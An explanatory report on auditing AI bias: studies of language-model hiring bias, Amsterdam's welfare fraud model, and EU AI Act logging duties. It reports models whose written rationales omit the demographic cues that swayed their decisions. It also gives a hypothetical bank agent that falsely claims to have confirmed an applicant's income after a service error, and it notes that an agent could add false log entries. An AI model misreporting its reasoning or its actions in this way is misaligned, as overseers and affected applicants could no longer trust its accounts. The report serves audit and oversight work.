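Four studies from 2026 changed different cues and asked models for different decisions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) added cultural markers, such as languages and hobbies, to anonymised résumés for jobs in Singapore. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) changed only names. Keita and colleagues changed names, titles, pronouns and some descriptive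 wording.

| Study | Applications | Models | Decision | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues (March) | 100 generated résumés, 41 versions of each | 18 | Choice between two résumés, or a score out of 100 | Markers of Chinese and Caucasian men did best; average gap of 6 to 7 points between the best and worst groups |
| Wang and colleagues (May) | 17,700 generated profiles, 8 versions of each | 29 | Choice between two candidates | Women selected 13% more often, Black candidates 8% more, disabled candidates 6% less |
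| Fuentes and Mueller (August) | 111 résumés | 3 | Hire or reject | No significant difference by race or gender |
| Keita and colleagues (November) | 2,484 public résumés, 12 versions of each | 5 | Salary estimate | Male versions 0.98% to 2.82% higher |

In the May study, each choice was between two candidates with different qualifications, so it was not a pure matched test. Wang and colleagues assigned the demographic labels independently of the qualifications and used a regression to estimate how much weight each model gave to the labels and to the qualifications. The 13% figure means that, given a man and a woman with equal qualifications, the models would choose the woman about 53% of the time. The figures in the table come from the 20 models that had undergone alignment, the later stage of training that adapts a model to human norms and preferences.

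In ten comparisons of aligned models with their unaligned versions, alignment multiplied the advantage of women and of Black candidates by about five and the penalty for disabled candidates by two and a half. But the unaligned models barely responded to anything in the résumés, and alignment also multiplied the weight given to qualifications by three to five. Much of the change may therefore reflect models learning to use the résumé at all, though this does not explain why women and Black candidates gained an advantage while disabled candidates were penalized. In the one model family with fully public training data, Wang and colleagues found less material about the equal treatment of disabled people than about race or gender, which suggests a cause but does not prove it.

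The March study shows that an anonymised résumé may still reveal an applicant's ethnicity. When Tan and colleagues asked models to guess ethnicity from the markers, the models were nearly always right, mainly because of the languages listed. The markers also changed the outcomes. This is a separate finding, because a model can infer ethnicity without acting on it, a distinction that *Beyond the Name* (2026) also draws in a study of Australian résumés. Some markers might be relevant to a job, since a robotics club could suggest technical skill. To check whether this explained the outcomes, the researchers tested four models on résumés that differed only in the language listed, for jobs with no language requirement. The version with the Chinese-associated language still won most often in all four.

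In the November study, the male versions also contained words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues therefore tested the effects of name and wording separately on 300 of the résumés, giving some male names the female wording and some female names the male wording. When the models acted as an ordinary recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models, by 1.2% to 1.5%. When the models acted as a senior expert with fairness training, they did so in only one. The male wording raised the estimate in every case. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap between the male and female versions, so the headline figures overstate the effect of the name alone.

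### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree about who benefits partly because they measure different outcomes. A model could recommend interviewing more women and still suggest lower salaries for them. Keita and colleagues say this might reconcile their result with an earlier finding that models favoured women in interview decisions, but they did not test it.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed that a model's bias can depend heavily on the prompt. With a simple prompt that warned against discrimination, four open models had racial gaps of less than two points. When they added Meta's name, location and culture to the prompt, the gap in one of the models, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all the models and settings, realistic details produced gaps of up to 12 points, always in favour of Black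 and female candidates. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

The August study used a modified version of the same task, but its prompt was closer to the simple one, with a role, a résumé and a request for a yes or no. Its null result may therefore be due more to the prompt than to the models. The test was also small, with only 111 pairs. If 10% of them flipped, the gap would have to be about eight percentage points or more for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. One of the three models, Llama-3-8B, accepted 95% of applicants, which left little room for a difference between groups.

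Fuentes and Mueller also used white-box access to find a direction in each model's activations that tracks how expert a person seems. Pushing the activations along it raised the smallest model's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 25%. Applicants' positions along such directions differed by demographic group even though hiring rates did not differ significantly. An auditor could treat this difference as a reason to test more prompts, but not as evidence of unfair decisions. In Llama-3-8B, rejected applicants often scored higher on this measure than accepted ones, so it did not always track what decided the outcome.

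The country may also matter, since the models favoured Black candidates in several American tests but put Malay and Indian candidates last in Singapore. One plausible explanation is that developers have trained their models mainly on American ideas of discrimination, but none of these studies tested it. The subtlety of the cues does not fully explain the contrast, because Karvonen and Marks found that models also favoured applicants who merely listed an affiliation with a historically Black college.

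*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) concludes that the effects of the audit instrument can be about as large as the demographic bias being measured. An auditor should therefore choose the prompt and outcome in advance, preferably the ones the employer uses, and report how much the result changes under reasonable alternatives.

### What stated rationales reveal

Asking models for two or three sentences of explanation before each decision had no reliable effect on fairness in tests by Tan and colleagues. The average gap between the best and worst groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in direct comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in shortlisting. But the gap narrowed for some models and widened for others, and none of the four tests for a consistent direction was statistically significant.

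Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in three leading commercial models when the prompt included details about Meta and the models answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

A keyword search and a review by another model, GPT-4o, found no mention of race or gender in any of the rationales. The researchers then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision flipped for 63 résumés when the demographic cue changed, and its reasoning never mentioned the cue. Some of those flips may have been due to chance, in which case there was no demographic reason to report, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 10 points or more.

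Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions. One language model proposes attributes that might affect a decision and, for each attribute, writes pairs of applications that differ in it. The software then looks for attributes that flip decisions significantly more often in one direction than the other, and another model checks whether the tested model's chain of thought cites them as a reason. The researchers call a bias "unverbalized" if the chain of thought cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

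One study tested seven models on hiring. Five favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-associated names or affiliations, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points, usually without citing the attribute. In a similar test on loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in one version and decided that good credit outweighed them in the other.

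The method is imperfect. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply a bias secretly, the software detected it in 34 of 40 cases. The software can find only attributes that the first model proposes, and about a third of the effects it flagged had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. The overall direction of the effects is harder to dismiss, because every flagged gender effect favoured women and every flagged race effect favoured minorities.

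Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics far more often than the other models, citing one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But a mention does not show that the attribute changed the decision. In loan cases, the software counted mentions even when Grok's responses described applicants' backgrounds as irrelevant.

The November study suggests the same gap between decisions and explanations. A male name raised several models' salary estimates, but it had almost no detectable effect on how warmly or assertively the models described the applicant when Keita and colleagues separately asked for hiring recommendations. The differences in the recommendations came mostly from words the researchers had put in the résumés.

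For a fairness auditor, a rationale that doesn't mention race or gender is almost no evidence that they didn't affect the decision. Claude 4 Sonnet mentioned the cue in none of 63 flipped cases, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on its true rate of mentioning the cue in that setting. If a rationale doesn't mention the cue, the odds that the cue swayed the decision would therefore fall by at most about 5%. In the loan example, where the model cited religion in 12.4% of flipped cases, they would fall by about 12%. Karvonen and Marks suggest that rationales may be more faithful on harder tasks, where a model needs to reason in writing to reach an answer. That possibility matters more for safety tests.

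Rationales are more useful when an auditor compares them across matched versions of an application. If an employment gap is acceptable in the rationale for one name but disqualifying in the rationale for another, the auditor has found a standard that changes with the applicant. A rejected candidate could also ask for a test of that one decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes auditing hiring software this way, one decision at a time. With a language model, the auditor would need to run each version many times, because a single changed decision could be due to chance.

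### Artificial applications and missing parts

Most of these tests used artificial applications. Language models wrote the résumés in the March and May studies, and the November study's came from a public collection apparently taken from a résumé-building website. Gaebler and colleagues started with real applications but made them partly artificial by replacing the names and colleges. The gaps show that a model responds to a cue, but they do not measure how much discrimination occurs in any labour market.

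Names also carry information about education, income and citizenship, so a gap between two names may partly reflect class. Similarly, Howard University, which is historically Black, and Georgetown University may differ in prestige as well as in the race they suggest. To investigate this, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of prompts to calculate the average difference in the open models' activations between Black and white applicants and between men and women. They then moved each new applicant's activations to the midpoint between the groups along those directions. This cut the gaps between colleges to below 2.5 points, which suggests that the models were responding largely to race. They acknowledge that this result does not rule out other explanations, and an auditor with only black-box access could not run the check.

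The studies also tested the models on their own, with the researchers' prompts. An employer's system may add other instructions, software that extracts text from résumés, a cutoff score and a recruiter who can overrule the result. Any of these could create, hide or remove a gap. If a company description alone can turn a 2-point gap into an 11-point one, testing the model on its own cannot show that an employer's product is fair. The auditor needs to run matched applications through the product itself, with the employer's prompts and settings, and repeat the test when the model changes. Keita and colleagues could not include GPT-3.5 in their follow-up experiment because it had been retired.

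## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: fairness tests before and during use

Few auditors can compare how fair a system looked before release with how fair it was in use, but Amsterdam let journalists do so. From 2019 to 2023, the city developed Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for possible investigation. It showed bias in its first fairness test, passed after an adjustment, and then showed different biases in a live pilot. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports presents the 2025 investigation it carried out with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

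Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. After using an algorithm to build risk profiles, the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud and resigned over the scandal in 2021, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article.

### What the model predicted

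When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can refer the application to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or make an unannounced home visit, and payments can be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening so that investigators would bother fewer people and find more errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection. People who receive too much have to pay it back, and the main aim was to spare them that debt, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

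The model calculated a risk score from 15 inputs and flagged any application that scored above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy", according to Lighthouse Reports' published methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The inputs covered income, assets, housing, addresses and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes.

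The city chose an explainable boosting machine for Smart Check so that staff could see which data had led to a flag. This type of model learns how much each value of an input should raise or lower the score, then adds up the results for all inputs. An inspector could see how much a third address adds to someone's score, but not whether non-Dutch applicants tend to have more addresses, so even a fully readable model needs testing on data about people. It is also unclear whether applicants benefited from the model's readability. In the Dutch legal article *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, Çapkurt (2025) could not establish whether the city told people why the model had flagged them.

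Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission (of which Çapkurt is vice-chair) and the consultancy Deloitte reviewed and approved the project. The city also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. In the pilot, employees completed a six-question checklist before passing a flagged application to investigators. Applicants could opt out of the model's screening, but nobody did.

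### Counting people wrongly flagged

Amsterdam's main fairness measure was the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, meaning that they needed no investigation. Lighthouse calls this the false positive share. The better-known false positive rate divides the number of wrongly flagged applicants by the number in the group who need no investigation. The city chose its measure because needless investigations harm people, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly.

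Lighthouse Reports published percentages for the first version of the model. For 1,000 applicants in each group, they work out as follows:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Needed no investigation | 530 | 403 |
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
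| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, the model was 29% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. Among applicants who needed no investigation, it was 70% more likely to flag the non-Dutch. The second gap is larger because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants in this data needed no investigation. Even if the city had equalised its own measure, non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation could still have been more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. Dutch applicants did worse on the measure in the last row, which is an example of how definitions of fairness conflict.

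The city's measure is easier to calculate than the false positive rate because it requires outcomes only for the people the model flagged. For the false positive rate, an auditor must also know how many unflagged applicants had nothing wrong, and nobody fully investigates most of them.

### The first model and its correction

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

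The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before automating a task. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The training data might explain this reversal. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it had no outcomes for people caseworkers had not investigated. Suppose caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on slight suspicion, but non-Dutch applicants only when something was plainly wrong. The records would then show problems in a larger share of the non-Dutch cases, even if both groups made errors equally often. A model trained on these records could learn to treat inputs more common among non-Dutch applicants as warning signs. The caseworkers' errors fit this explanation but do not prove it. The city also admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective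 interpretation, so prejudice in the labels could have had a similar effect.

The city reweighted the training data to correct the bias by nationality, so that some past cases counted for more and others for less. Suppose the records cover 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them investigation-worthy. The developer gives a weight of 1.25 to the 40 Western cases that are investigation-worthy and to the 40 non-Western cases that are not. The other cases get a weight of about 0.83. Each of the four categories then counts as 50 cases, and nationality no longer predicts the label. Inputs that merely track nationality are therefore less useful for predicting the label.

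The city adjusted its weights in these directions, and the correction worked on the pre-pilot data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny.

After the reweighting, the model was still more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be flagged, and this gap grew. A city spokesperson later said that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results by nationality could hide unequal treatment of a smaller group, such as women with a migration background.

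### What happened in the pilot

From April to August 2023, the model scored 1,582 real applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%, according to Çapkurt. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps had reversed since the first model's test. The reporters also found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children.

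Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly increased the number of investigations, while flagged cases were barely more or less likely to deserve investigation than under the old process. But according to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, its final evaluation concluded that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two methods on the same applications. Any comparison therefore depends partly on how similar the pilot's applicants were to earlier ones.

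### Why the bias changed

The reversal by nationality could be an overcorrection. The city chose its weights to cancel a pattern in old records, and if that pattern was weaker among people who applied in 2023, the same weights would correct too much.

Overcorrection is a poorer explanation for why the bias switched from men to women. The city never corrected for sex, and the reweighted model was still biased against men on the earlier applications, but against women on the new ones. The change must therefore have come from the applicants, from how staff judged their applications, or from chance.

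The procedure for judging flagged cases changed with the pilot. Before it, experts reviewed flagged cases in an exercise that affected nobody. During the pilot, employees handled live cases with a checklist and training meant to stop them trusting the model too readily. The same application might count as wrongly flagged under one procedure but not the other.

Lighthouse suspects that the 0.56 threshold was also too low. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold alone does not explain why the errors shifted from one group to the other.

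In a pilot this small, the 22% difference may well be due to chance. Suppose half of the applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong. The model would then have wrongly flagged about 112 of 791 women (14.2%) and 92 of 791 men (11.6%). That gap is 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.3 points, so the true gap could be zero. The real numbers may have been different, but this rough calculation fits the city's conclusion that its bias analysis was inconclusive. The pilot was also too small to show that the model treated men and women alike.

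The fairness result from before the pilot applied only to the applicants and period that the city had tested. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, still gives that result, describing the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot. The entry lists the model as out of use but leaves out what happened in the pilot.

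### What the reporters could inspect

Lighthouse requested the code and documents under public records law and expected Amsterdam to resist. Similar requests elsewhere had taken more than a year, and Rotterdam had told Lighthouse that the city had never tested its welfare model for bias against vulnerable groups. Amsterdam handed over the material at once, including several versions of the model, so the reporters could invent an applicant and see how the model would score that person. They also interviewed the officials who built the system and the people who opposed it.

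European data protection law barred the city from sharing real applicants' records, so the reporters wrote tests for city officials to run on the real data. The officials then returned the totals. The results covered the training and test data, the data from before the pilot and the pilot itself, broken down by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood. An outsider with only black-box access could have scored invented applicants but not counted how many real people the model had wrongly flagged.

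The reporters still had to trust the city, which could have returned false figures. Lighthouse saw no sign of this, and the totals largely agreed with internal reports that the city had not published. But the city could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test sets. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same. The reporters could not compare combined groups, such as women with a migration background, so they could not use the totals to assess de Zwart's objection.

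Nobody had full outcomes for applicants who were not investigated. Staff could still refer an unflagged application to investigators if something looked wrong, but a mistake that neither the model nor the staff noticed would be recorded as a correct decision. The pilot therefore could not show how much fraud the model missed, or whether it missed more in one group than another.

### The decision to stop

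In March 2022, the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, had told the city to abandon the project. It objected to using birth year as a sign of risk, to the lack of democratic control, and to processing so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the pilot's 1,582 applications would include about 47 fraudulent ones. Even if the model had caught them all, nearly nine in ten of its 408 flags would have been for applications with honest mistakes or nothing wrong.

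The city responded by removing age and some other inputs but went ahead with the pilot. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work. The city put the project's eventual cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

In November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to stop, arguing that it had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot later that month. He said this was because the city could not exclude bias "with certainty". Çapkurt points out that nobody can do that, and that the real question is how much bias is acceptable. Groot Wassink later gave a more political explanation, telling councillors that he would have struggled to defend a pilot that revealed enormous bias. The councillors endorsed his decision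 the following April.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters that stopping the pilot was also a choice, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by the time the Pulitzer Center article appeared.

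Berkers and Chen have a point, since the city stopped the model over a kind of bias that it had not systematically tried to correct in its staff. But replacing the caseworkers would make sense only if the model were fairer or more accurate, and the reporters found no good evidence of either from the pilot. The city could have collected more evidence by scoring applications without acting on the scores, as it had in the first test. With enough applicants, that would have reduced the uncertainty about bias.

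It would not have satisfied the Participation Council, which considered the experiment itself a threat to applicants' rights. De Koning and de Zwart had both followed the project closely and still disagreed about whether it should continue. De Zwart objected more fundamentally to judging people by data about past behaviour, and even full access to the model could not resolve that objection.

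## The EU AI Act's logging duty: what is recorded and who may read it

Reporters could study Amsterdam's model closely because the city had kept its records and agreed to share them. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require automatic logs of what some AI systems do. The duty covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants, scores people for credit or assesses claims for public benefits, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices. It falls on both the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

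### What a system must record

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. "Risk" here includes risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination.

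The Act lists the minimum contents of a log for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, any input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An auditor could use these entries to look for wrong matches but not missed ones, because the log need not include inputs that produced no match.

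Hiring and credit tools have no such list. A provider could log little more than times and error messages and argue that these were the relevant events. A regulator would then have to decide whether that was enough.

### When the duty starts

The logging duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed it. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the first formal changes to the Act since its adoption in 2024, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment itself, blames the delay on late technical standards and on member states that had not yet set up their regulators. It sets these dates:

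| High-risk system | Logging duty applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for older systems also covers copies sold later. If a provider sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that tool in later years without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. AI companies update their products often, so many will lose the exemption, but providers and regulators may disagree about whether a routine model update is a significant change in design.

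The amendment postponed the logging duty but did not change its wording. However, the European Commission can limit the duty for some regulated products if another EU law already protects people at least as well.

### How long companies must keep the logs

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, contains this rule. Deployers have the same duty under the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Banks keep their logs under the rules for financial records.

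The words "under their control" matter when one company uses a system that another hosts. An employer may have no copy of the log if the vendor runs the software. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns deployers not to rely on a supplier's logs, because a system can remain in use after the subscription ends.

Six months is a short retention period for an audit. A rejected applicant who complains after eight months may find that the log has been deleted, and an auditor who wants to examine a full year of hiring decisions may find logs for only half of it. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, but the list of required documents does not include the logs or the model itself.

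### Who may read them

The main readers are the national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act. They must give reasons when they request logs, and the provider must then hand over any it controls, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 74* gives these authorities full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and test data, where they need it for their work. An authority can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and audits using the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The article does not mention a model's weights, which determine much more of a language model's behaviour than the source code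 does. The authorities must keep what they receive confidential.

Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also ask for information, but only through the market surveillance authority. The authority must respond without undue delay and, if necessary, get the material from the company. While the amendment was still a proposal, Ireland's human rights commission (IHREC) called for changes to help such bodies obtain and understand the documents promptly, in its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*. The final text requires accessible language and a machine-readable format but sets no deadline in days.

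The European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. It can order a company to keep data, explain its system and give access to it. It can also inspect premises, question staff and appoint independent auditors. An outside auditor could therefore read a company's logs against the company's wishes only if the AI Office appointed that auditor.

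The Act gives researchers, journalists and rejected applicants no general right to read the logs. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and data protection law lets people request their own data, but neither rule would let an outsider compare thousands of applicants. Public records law, which opened Amsterdam's files, would not usually apply to a private bank.

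Most of the listed uses do not require an outside audit either. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* reproduces the rule that providers assess their own systems for hiring, credit and every other listed use except biometrics. The provider checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that the development process matches that documentation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. Biometric systems and some regulated products can require assessment by a "notified body", an outside organisation that a member state has approved for this work.

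The EU requires much more evidence about hiring tools than New York does, but the provider judges that evidence and the public sees little of it. New York requires an independent auditor and a public summary, although the audit has to report little more than selection rates.

### What a useful log entry contains

Because the Act leaves the contents of most logs open, what an auditor can learn depends on what the provider decided to record. This invented entry from a loan system would support both safety and fairness checks:

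| Field | Example | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07 | See whether the decision came before or after an update |
| Applicant code | A-20817 | Link the entry to other records without using a name |
| Input | Income €31,000, debts €9,400, two years in current job | Run the application again with one detail changed |
| Model version and settings | Version 4.2, passing score 60 | Use the same model and passing score in the new run |
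| Output | Score 57, reject | Calculate how often the tool rejects each group |
| Human decision | Approved by officer 12, who cited a new contract | Separate the tool's effect from that of the staff |

With the input and the model version, an auditor can run a matched-application test on real applications rather than the artificial résumés used in most research. This works only if the provider has kept that version of the model.

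The human decision matters because the Act requires that people be able to override a high-risk system, and their overrides can create or remove a gap between groups. Suppose a tool rejects 100 of 200 applicants in each of two groups. Staff then approve 30 of the rejected applicants in one group and 10 in the other. The final approval rates are 65% and 55%, although the tool rejected both groups at the same rate. An auditor would need logs of both the tool's outputs and the final decisions to find the gap and see that it came from the overrides.

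aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends also giving each dataset and each training run its own identifier. If a model starts rejecting everyone with a certain type of employment contract, the engineers can then trace the fault to the data that produced that version.

An AI agent's log has to be longer, because a single task can involve dozens of steps. Suppose the bank tells its agent to confirm an applicant's income with a payroll service. The agent sends the query, the service returns an error, and the agent writes that it has confirmed the income and approves the loan. If the log contained only the agent's reasoning and the approval, an auditor could not tell that the confirmation was false. To find that out, the auditor needs the agent's instructions, the exact query, the service's reply and the final action, each with a timestamp.

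The log should also label reasoning text as the model's own account, since it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its output. For the same reason, the software that carries out the agent's queries should record them, and the agent should not be able to edit the record. Article 12 does not mention reasoning text, and a deployer cannot log reasoning text that the developer withholds from its customers.

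### Why logs often lack demographic data

The loan entry above doesn't record the applicant's ethnicity. An engineer investigating a fault usually doesn't need it, but an auditor can't calculate approval rates by ethnicity unless it is recorded somewhere. Developers often leave such details out of a model's inputs to avoid discrimination, as Amsterdam did with gender and nationality, so a log of the inputs won't contain them.

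European data protection law also restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on that list, so companies can more easily keep the data they need to compare men with women or one age group with another.

Article 4a of the amended Act lets companies use special-category data to detect and correct bias. A similar exception previously covered only providers of high-risk systems, but Article 4a also covers deployers and other AI systems. It already applies, so companies can look for bias before the duties on high-risk systems begin. They may use the data only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must also restrict access to it, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention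 period has ended, whichever comes first.

A bank could keep ethnicity in a separate file under the same applicant codes as the log. It could join the two, calculate each group's approval rate and later delete the file, leaving the log intact. The exception does not oblige anyone to supply the data, so the bank would still have applicants who decline to answer, as in New York.

One of the conditions in Article 4a makes independent audits harder, because it forbids other parties to receive or access the sensitive data. The article does not specify whether an auditor working under the company's instructions counts as another party, but an independent auditor very likely would. Such an auditor could receive only totals, as the reporters did in Amsterdam, and nobody could check those totals once the company had deleted the data.

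### Detecting changes to old entries

The Act requires high-risk systems to resist tampering by unauthorised outsiders, but Article 12 does not require logs to reveal changes made by the company that keeps them. A hash chain can reveal such changes with little overhead.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash:

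H₁ = hash(entry 1)

H₂ = hash(entry 2, H₁)

H₃ = hash(entry 3, H₂)

A toy hash function shows the effect. It multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the score in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so its hash is its score. Suppose a bank has three applicants and wrongly rejects the first, who scored 62 when the passing score was 60. To hide the mistake, the bank later changes the 62 to 58.

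| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Altered score | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 062 | 58 | 058 |
| 2 | 48 | 342 | 48 | 194 |
| 3 | 71 | 725 | 71 | 249 |

If the bank changes only the score, the first entry no longer matches its hash. If it also recalculates all three hashes, the log is consistent again, but the final hash is now 249. An auditor who received the original final hash, 725, can see that somebody has changed the log. Without that original hash, the auditor could not tell the altered log from an unaltered one.

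The bank could easily cheat the toy function by changing a second entry to restore the final hash. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make this infeasible. The auditor also needs new hashes regularly, because each one protects only the entries made before it. If the auditor collects a hash once a month, the bank could rewrite up to a month of entries undetected.

A hash chain cannot prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the system recorded that an officer had reviewed an application when nobody had, the chain would preserve the false entry. An agent with access to its own log could also add false entries.

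The chain also cannot prove that the software recorded every event. If the software never logged some rejected applications, the hashes would still match. An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the log with a separate record. If the bank's customer database contains 1,000 loan applications for March and the log contains 960, the bank has to explain the missing 40.

### The logging standard

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970. It describes common capabilities, requirements and an "information model" for logging events. A shared model could let auditors use the same software to read logs from different companies. But companies are meant to use the standard alongside a risk management system, so what they log may still depend on which risks they have identified.

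Voting on a draft of the ISO/IEC standard for AI system logging ended on 10 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026). In September, StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still listed the standard as a final draft. The European version may not be published until June 2027, the date iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* gave early in 2026. That is less than six months before the logging duty begins for hiring and credit tools.

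The European version could matter more to companies than the international one. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal as a "harmonised standard" for the Act, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the requirements it covers. Until that happens, providers must interpret Article 12 for themselves.

### Privacy and cost

A detailed log is a privacy risk. A loan log contains people's incomes and debts, which a hacker could steal. It also records how often each officer overrules the tool, and a manager could use that record to pressure staff into agreeing with the tool.

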